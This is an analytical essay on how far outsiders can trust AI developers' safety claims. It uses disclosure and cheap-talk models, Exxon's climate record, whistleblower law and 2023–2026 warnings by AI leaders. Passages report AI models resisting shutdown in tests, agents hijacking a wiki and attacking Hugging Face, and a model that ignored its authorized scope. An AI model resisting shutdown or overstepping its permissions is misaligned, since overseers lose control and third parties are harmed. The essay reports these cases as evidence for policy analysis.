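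Evaluators depend on developers more for some models than for others. METR lists its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The maker of an open-weight model can't punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing access.

Outsiders may also depend on one another. METR's donors include the AI Security Institute, another evaluator, so a reader shouldn't treat agreement between the two as fully independent confirmation. Their tests still have value, especially where each ran its own. People within a single organization can also share assumptions. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup it looked at. METR leaned weakly towards thinking its staff were closer to the truth, because they knew its earlier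 finding that people overestimate such gains, but it also considered that they might be relying on that finding too heavily.

Someone defending outsiders could reply that outsiders' errors differ from company to company and from critic to critic, so many cancel out, while insiders at one developer all face the same pressure. If the insider underestimates risk by a factor of five and an outsider overestimates it by the same factor, averaging their estimates gives a score of 0.20, much better than either alone. But if the outsider has picked up the insider's bias, the average scores 0.69, slightly worse than the insider alone. This defense depends on whether critics err in different directions.

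The evidence is mixed on whether combining different groups' judgments reduces error. Students were too optimistic about finishing their own work and observers were too pessimistic about it, so combining their predictions would have helped. In METR's trial, however, economists, machine-learning researchers and programmers all wrongly expected AI to save time, so averaging their predictions would not have corrected the error. Outsiders who judge AI risk often read the same system cards and few evaluations, which would make their errors more alike.

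Even a modest correlation between outside critics' errors limits how accurate they can be as a group. If each critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the errors are unrelated, four unbiased critics are together as accurate as one insider whose bias the reader can correct exactly. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25 or more, no number of critics will be more accurate than that insider. Someone could estimate the correlation by asking critics to predict things that will soon be known, such as the next model's test scores, and checking how often they err in the same direction. This would not settle how they err about catastrophe, but it would be better than just counting the critics.

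Differences in an evaluator's bias from company to company help less than the reply suggests. If an evaluator is too harsh on OpenAI and too lenient on Anthropic, the errors may cancel in an estimate for the whole industry, but a regulator deciding about one OpenAI model still gets a risk estimate that is too high. Comparisons between companies are more accurate when the evaluator makes the same mistake with all of them. An evaluator that overstated every developer's risk by a factor of five would still rank the developers correctly, even though each estimate would be wrong.

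## Why a reassurance counts for less when the data stay private

An insider's estimate helps outsiders only if they are told what it really is, and the public hears what the company publishes. The argument for deferring therefore depends on its third premise, that developers report what they conclude. This premise can be false even when a company's scientists have good evidence and interpret it correctly. ExxonMobil's record on climate change is a well-documented example.

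### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. It compares the 16 temperature projections found in them, dating from 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. The projections appeared in seven internal memos and five published papers.

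Ten of the 16 projections agreed with later measurements, within the margin of error. Some graphs showed several scenarios, and counting each graph or table once, ten of 12 agreed. The paper therefore reports that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent academic and government models. Their projections averaged 67% on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

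In 1985, the Exxon scientist leading this work described the company's modelling internally as "state of the art". The company's scientists correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000. Yet in 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2005, he told a television interviewer that natural climate changes had to do with sunspots and the wobble of the Earth, and that scientists could not yet tell whether people were causing the warming.

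Someone who deferred to Exxon's chief executive would have done badly, even though deferring to the company's scientists would have served them well. Evidence that a company's experts are good at their jobs therefore doesn't show that the company is candid.

Some of this was public, in the five published papers. The documents can't show what Raymond believed, although an internal briefing with one of the projections had circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982. Two of the paper's authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund funded Supran and colleagues. These interests matter less because anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

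Outsiders could more easily catch Exxon misleading people than they can catch an AI developer. University and government scientists studied the same climate as Exxon and had climate models about as good as the company's. Outsiders can't study a frontier developer's unreleased AI model in the same way unless the company gives them access. Exxon is only one notorious case, though, so it is weak evidence of how often AI developers mislead people.

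### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. The further apart their interests are, the fewer and wider the possible ranges become.

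Suppose a developer knows how risky its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to equal the risk. The developer wants them a little laxer, by an amount b, and both care about the squared distance from what they want. A standard version of the model then gives these results:

- If b = 0, the developer can report the exact risk and the regulator can believe it.
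- If b = 0.1, the developer can usefully say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7".
- If b is 0.25 or more, nothing the developer says is informative.

When b = 0.1, the regulator sets safeguards at the midpoint of the range the developer reports, which is 0.35 for "below 0.7" and 0.85 for "above 0.7". A developer whose model has a risk of 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so either message suits it. Developers with lower risks prefer the reassuring message and those with higher risks prefer the alarming one, which makes both messages believable. More precise reports would not be believable, because if the regulator took them at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the developer would lower its report further.

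The developer in this example never lies, but its reassurance is still a poor guide to the risk because it covers 70% of the scale. The risk could be 0.05 or 0.65. The warning covers only 30%, which is one reason to treat alarms from a company's leaders differently from reassurances.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but the listener learns nothing if one gains exactly what the other loses. AI developers fall between these extremes. Their staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and their business probably would too, so they have no wish to hide a danger from themselves. But they bear most of the loss from a delayed release, while they would share the harm of a bad one with the whole world. Their interests probably differ more from the public's just before a launch, or when a rival is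 ahead, than when they publish research on a model they have retired.

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" risk look a little like the ranges in the theory, but they may be vague because the evidence is, so the wording isn't proof of a motive. The theory also ignores that many people dislike lying and will tell the truth even when it somewhat hurts their interests. On the other hand, it assumes the listener knows how far the speaker's interests differ from his own. A reader who thinks a developer's interests match his will take "very low" more literally than he should.

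### What silence means when a company could show its evidence

A developer that can prove its claims is in a different position. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

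Suppose many companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If none of them shows its results, outsiders will assume each one scores 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by showing its results. The remaining companies average 0.25, so those above 0.25 show theirs too. This continues until only the least safe company has nothing to gain by showing its results. Outsiders are then right to assume the worst about any company that withholds them.

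Milgrom's proof is shorter. A seller who can always show his data never has to accept buyers rating his product below its true quality. Buyers who understand the situation are right on average, so if they never rate a product too low, they can't ever rate one too high either.

Disclosure usually costs something, though. Let c be the cost, in the same units as safety, and suppose a company wants outsiders to think it as safe as possible. A company with safety s gets s − c if it discloses. If all the companies below some level t stay silent, outsiders credit each of them with the average, t ÷ 2. The company exactly at t is indifferent:

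t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Average safety of silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Those below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.2, silence is still bad news, since the average company scores 0.5 and the average silent one scores 0.2. But a particular silent company could score 0.39 or 0.01. When disclosure costs 0.5, outsiders learn nothing from silence. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find the same pattern in a model of a company and its investors. When investors know that the manager has information, he discloses only sufficiently good news. They also find that more public information can make him more likely to disclose. If this carries over to AI, independent tests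 of released models might also prompt a developer to disclose some of its private results.

A developer can't rely on outsiders to treat its silence about an unreleased model as a sign of quality, because they have no other way of knowing that the model is safe. Silence is sometimes a sign of quality in other fields. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants also don't disclose their hygiene ratings. A famous school can presumably stay silent because applicants already know it is good.

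### Choosing which tests to show

Developers usually publish some results and leave out others, a case Milgrom also covered. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item he was shown.

To interpret published safety scores well, a reader has to know how many tests the company ran. Suppose a model's scores on different safety tests are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest. If the company ran four tests and published all the scores, they would average about 0.5. If it ran forty and published the best four, those would average about 0.94. An average of 0.94 should therefore impress a reader if the company ran only four tests, but not if it chose the best four of forty.

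Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that in a better model the buyer couldn't check how many pieces of data the seller has, but he didn't pursue it. Someone reading a system card likewise can't check how many test results the developer has. A developer could easily help by publishing a complete list of the safety tests it ran on a model, including those that broke, without giving the questions or answers.

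### How real secrets protect convenient ones

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as keeping methods from rivals and dangerous knowledge from attackers, so their silence is weaker evidence of bad news than a car dealer's would be. But these reasons also make it easier for a company to hide bad news that it could safely publish.

The worked example can show how much easier. Suppose disclosure costs half the companies 0.2, as before, while the other half can't disclose at any price because their results are too dangerous. Outsiders can't tell the two halves apart. A company in the first half now discloses only if its safety is above a level t that solves:

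t − 0.2 = (0.5 + 0.5 × t²) ÷ (1 + t)

The right-hand side is the average safety of all the silent companies. The solution is t ≈ 0.63, up from 0.4 when every company could disclose. More companies hide their results because outsiders now have an innocent explanation for silence. Outsiders assign every silent company a safety of about 0.43. The companies that chose to stay silent average only 0.31, so they look safer than they are. The companies with dangerous secrets average 0.5 and look less safe than they are, so they would benefit if outsiders could tell the two groups apart.

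Outsiders can first ask whether a developer's stated reason for withholding information applies to that information. The risk of helping a terrorist is a reason to withhold a protocol for growing a pathogen, but not the number of people who took part in a trial. When METR published the wording of Anthropic's staff survey, it seems no one thought this would help an attacker or a rival, but the wording considerably weakened the company's evidence.

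Outsiders can learn more from a developer's pattern of withholding than from any single missing result. If a developer withholds every result on some topic, outsiders can't infer anything about a particular result from its absence. If it withholds 90% of its bad results and 30% of its good ones, the odds that a result was bad triple once outsiders know it was withheld. A developer could show that its decisions to publish don't depend on the results by announcing, before it runs the tests, which results it will publish. This would work for the routine tests in a system card, but not for a test that staff think of halfway through an investigation.

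Many secrets also need protection only for a time. Once a developer has fixed a security hole, or its rivals have found the same training method, it can publish the old results, and outsiders can see whether it had been hiding bad news. California's SB-53 makes this a little easier. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, so the explanation can be vague. It must also keep the original for five years, though the redaction rule doesn't guarantee that the public will ever see it.

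### Whether staff can contradict the company

Employees who have seen the evidence can tell outsiders when a reassurance is false, if they are free to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI used to discourage this. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

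In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking up. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

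Such agreements make it harder to learn anything from former staff's silence. Suppose ten worried people leave a company. If each has a 40% chance of speaking out, the chance that all ten stay quiet is about 0.6%, so an outsider who hears nothing can be fairly sure that fewer than ten worried people left. If the threat of losing their shares cuts each person's chance of speaking out to 5%, the chance that all ten stay quiet rises to about 60%.

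Even a company's directors may doubt that they are getting the truth. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One of them, Helen Toner, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI misled anyone about risk. But these directors felt unable to rely on what they heard even though they could demand documents and question executives, and the public has much less information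 than they had.

Since 1 January 2026, SB-53 has protected AI employees who report dangers if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). These "covered employees" may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that any employee, covered or not, may report a breach of the act itself, such as a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. So for the first time, an employee who knows that her company's published safety claims are misleading has legal protection if she tells the government.

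The protection has some large gaps:

- It leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often hire contractors to test their models.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue.
- It is unclear which employees are "covered", and a court may have to decide.

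*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that such activity can be dangerous, as the atomic tests in Nevada were.

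SB-53 does help when outsiders can't tell why a company dismissed an employee who raised safety concerns, a problem that Sayidali and colleagues illustrate with a recent case. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB-53, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But worries about child safety would often fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee in a similar dispute might have to rely on older laws.

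A whistleblower's report may not reach the public either. SB-53 protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention journalists. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary without names. Until then, hearing of no whistleblowers at a company doesn't mean there are none.

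Other protections are newer or still proposals. New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, and Tam, in *United States*, notes that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower rules. A federal bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November 2026, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through in September. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill that includes whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosing risks and reporting incidents.

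### What a false reassurance costs the company

A defender of deference can reply that developers' statements aren't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, which carries no penalty for lying, at one end of a range and evidence that nobody can fake at the other. Most real statements fall between the two, because a liar who gets caught faces consequences. An AI developer could lose customers, be sued or see its best researchers leave.

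Let G be what the company gains from a false reassurance, L what it loses if people find out, and q the chance that they do. Lying pays if:

G > q × L

Secrecy lowers q, the chance that a lie is discovered, which matters more than how angry people would be if they found out. The prospect of losing $1 billion deters a company from a lie worth $100 million if q is 50%, but not if it is 5%.

Reputation works well as a check on claims that outsiders will soon be able to test. If a developer announces that a released model resists a certain attack, thousands of users can try the attack that week. Incidents with victims outside the company are also fairly likely to be discovered. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki, but Reuters found out. Reputation is a much weaker check on claims about a model that is never released, or on a claim that the chance of a catastrophe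 is one in a thousand, since the catastrophe will probably not happen even if the true risk is twenty times higher. It also depends on the company caring what people will think in a few years. If Shlegeris and Patel are right that a company with a decisive lead might stop selling its best models, its reputation with customers would have the least influence on it just when its safety claims were most important.

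SB-53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception sensibly protects companies that get a risk wrong honestly and reasonably, but it also makes falsehood hard to prove. Calling a risk "very low" is a judgment, so the Attorney General, who alone can bring a case, would need internal records to show that staff believed something else. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, for companies with revenues above $500 million a year. A false statement in a share prospectus could cost far more, but a prospectus is about what matters to investors.

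Liability also doesn't cover statements that overstate the evidence without being lies. Anthropic's summary of its staff survey made the evidence seem stronger than it was by counting a missing answer as a no. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion, so it would be hard to call that conclusion false.

It can be hard even to tell which developers SB-53 covers. The law applies to those that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and many companies don't publish how many they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify.

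Better checking would do more than larger fines because it would make every false claim more likely to be discovered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB-53 as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while letting government verify it, and says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The act currently gives the state mostly summaries that the companies write themselves. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, but they will check whether companies comply with the law, which is different from checking their estimates of risk.

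Staff who have seen the evidence can recognise a false reassurance that the public would never detect, and they can punish it by leaving. That threat is serious because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But staff leave, or threaten to, for many reasons. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of a lack of candour, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned and he returned. They may have had good grounds for siding with him, but they also held shares that could have lost value, and few of them could have known what he had told the board.

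How well staff protect outsiders from false reassurances depends mostly on how many of them know the truth. If each employee who knows that a reassurance is false has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five such employees and 64% with fifty. A false statement about a model that hundreds of employees use every day is therefore more likely to be exposed than one about a restricted test that a handful of people saw. Developers could make their reassurances more believable by letting more of their own staff read the full evidence, which would reveal nothing to rivals unless somebody leaked it. Where the evidence is itself dangerous, as in biology, developers have good reason to restrict access, and outsiders can infer less from the staff's silence.

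## What to infer when company leaders give high estimates of catastrophe

Several people who run frontier developers have said that AI could kill everyone, and they keep building it. A leader can sincerely fear this without knowing anything that outsiders don't, and some warnings harm the speaker's interests less than they appear to. These are reasons to be careful about trusting the warnings more than a company's reassurances, even though the company profits from the reassurances and the warnings seem to go against the speakers' interests.

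### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers. The statement gave no probability, so someone could have signed it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

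Some leaders have given numerical estimates. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Népszava's *„A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget”* still quoted that figure in 2026. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%.

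In July 2026, employees warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), of "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

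Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

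Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His most specific warning was that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

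Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists Hassabis among those who agreed that the pace should slow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

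Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed outright. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, in an excerpt published in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He also put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that, weeks earlier, Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

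### What the figures leave undefined

These statements are hard to compare because the speakers were not all talking about the same thing.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Not stated |
| Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | End of humanity | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
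| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None | AI outruns human understanding or control | Not stated |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None ("could") | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Huang, September 2026 | 0% | End of the world | By 2030 |

A civilization-scale catastrophe could leave most people alive, so someone could accept Amodei's 25% estimate and still put the chance of extinction at 2%. Hubinger's ten years run until 2036, so someone who expected all the danger to come after 2030 could agree with both Hubinger and Huang, even though they seem to contradict each other.

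None of the figures is conditional on, for example, whether governments regulate AI or companies slow down. Amodei now thinks this makes such figures misleading. When CNN asked him in September 2026 for the probability that AI would kill people, he said there was some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high". He preferred to say that the chance is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he likewise rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

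It is useful to know which choices would change the risk. But anyone who has a view on how likely the right path is still has an overall estimate, whether or not they state it. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, and let q be the chance that the world takes the right path:

overall risk = q × 1% + (1 − q) × 30%

The overall risk is 9.7% if q is 70% and 21.3% if q is 30%. So two people could agree completely about the technology and still give estimates near opposite ends of Amodei's old range because one is more hopeful about politics. A developer's private test results provide very little evidence about q.

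### A warning as evidence

Courts have long treated a statement against the speaker's interest as more believable than other hearsay, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. A likelihood ratio expresses this reasoning by dividing the probability of the statement if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

A hypothetical company leader would harm her own interests by publicly warning of a catastrophe. There is a 30% chance that she will give the warning if she fears a catastrophe, and a 3% chance if she doesn't. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds that she is afraid by 30 ÷ 3 = 10, which is strong evidence that she is sincere.

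An outsider mostly wants to know about the danger, though, and her fear is only as informative as its causes. Let "danger" mean that a careful person who had seen all the companies' evidence would think the risk was high. Suppose that a leader comes to fear catastrophe 80% of the time if there is danger and 20% of the time if there isn't. Then:

- P(warning | danger) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.246
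- P(warning | no danger) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.084

The ratio is about 2.9. An outsider who started with a 10% chance that there was danger should now think it is 25%.

Now suppose the leader belongs to a group that tends to be afraid whatever the evidence shows, so she would fear catastrophe 60% of the time even without danger. The second probability rises to 0.192 and the ratio falls to about 1.3. The outsider should raise their estimate only from 10% to 12%, although the leader is just as sincere.

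The next table adds a leader who gains something by warning. She warns 60% of the time if she is afraid and 30% of the time if she isn't.

| Chance of danger after the warning (10% before it) | Warning is costly | Warning pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fear depends mostly on the evidence | 25% | 14% |
| Fear would probably be there anyway | 12% | 11% |

With these numbers, a costly warning from a leader who would have been afraid anyway is slightly weaker evidence of danger than a profitable warning from one who responds to evidence. Commentators mostly argue about whether the leaders mean what they say, but it matters just as much whether they would have said it regardless of what their companies found.

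### Whether the warnings were costly

Amodei's warnings have done him some political harm. According to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), Huang pressed him about them at the White House, and President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Warnings also make regulation more likely and could put off customers.

Such warnings don't seem to have put off investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and reported that some had tried to resist being shut down in tests. By the fourth day of the company's investor meetings, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as it was selling, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

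Heavy demand for the shares doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect on their price. Anthropic offered only about 6% of the company, so a small number of enthusiasts could have bought it all, and The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the middle of the price range valued the company no higher than in May. But the concerns that article raised were computing costs, slowing growth and the founders' control of the votes. An investor who stayed away said in Kiplinger's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that his concerns were not about the technology. If talk of extinction did lower the price, these other concerns hid the effect.

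Altman appeared to make a larger sacrifice, but he may have given up very little. On the day of Amodei's September essay, he told Fortune that selling shares in OpenAI in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of growing concerns about safety. A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that a sale could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

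Musk had even less to lose by agreeing. His company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so a slowdown at the frontier could have helped it catch up. Anthropic was also a major customer of his data centres. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and he announced xAI that July.

### Six explanations for the warnings

Leaders could have several reasons for warning about their own products, and each reason leads one to expect different behaviour.

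| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Informed alarm | Leaders change their minds when private evidence arrives, and outsiders who see the evidence grow more worried too |
| Sincere alarm that owes nothing to private data | The fear is older than the data and changes little, but leaders accept real costs because of it |
| Advertising of power | Warnings stress how capable the products are, come before launches and share sales, and don't reduce sales |
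| A wish for rules that burden rivals | Leaders propose rules that cost their competitors more than themselves |
| Recruitment | Warnings come with claims to be the careful company, and with restraint that researchers can see |
| Legal or moral cover | Companies put broad warnings on record and carry on as before |

The timing supports the explanation that these high estimates are advertising. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown ten weeks before Anthropic sold its shares, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was telling investors that it could eventually sell into a $30 trillion market.

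But the companies also did things that make bad advertising. OpenAI paused training on its latest models for about two weeks in August, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable ones from 20 September to 1 October. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). People may be impressed by a model that is too powerful to release, but few businesses want to give their passwords to a model that ignores its limits.

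Anthropic also understated how fast its models were improving, whereas a company that wanted to seem more powerful than it was would have overstated it. METR compared the company's public risk report of August 2026 with private data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reports.

The pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would have been a few months earlier, because by August everyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have paused too. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It may have fixed the problem in that time, but outsiders can't tell how much revenue it lost and how much was only delayed.

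Legal protection is a good explanation for the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. A company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed to investors, and Anthropic listed 97 pages of risks. It had reason to include extinction even if none of its executives took it seriously. So a reader who already knows what Amodei thinks learns almost nothing more from the prospectus.

It is harder to rule out that leaders give high estimates as moral cover, so that they can later say they warned everyone. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*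 (2026). A leader who only wanted moral cover might behave like this.

A frightened leader might do the same if he thought that pausing while others continued would let someone more careless take the lead. What happened in February is therefore poor evidence that the leader is insincere, but it shows that a leader's growing alarm doesn't reliably make his company more cautious.

Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn is harder to explain as cover. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic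 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Business Times) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other staff would follow, though smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the delay.

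Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the postponement. The postponement became public around the time of a share sale, when a company has most reason to look fast. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and if the company exaggerated how fast it was, it gave up less by postponing than it appeared to.

Warnings of catastrophe can support rules that burden a company's rivals. David Sacks, a technology investor, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives, and China's *Global Times* accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". A leading company does gain from a rule that holds all developers at their current positions. Amodei also wants to keep chip export controls, which hold back Chinese developers and do little harm to Anthropic.

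His other proposals fit this explanation less well. He wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed. But the company's own draft bill would override some state laws, so its record on this is mixed. The explanation also doesn't account for Altman's support, unless he thought OpenAI would do better in a slower race.

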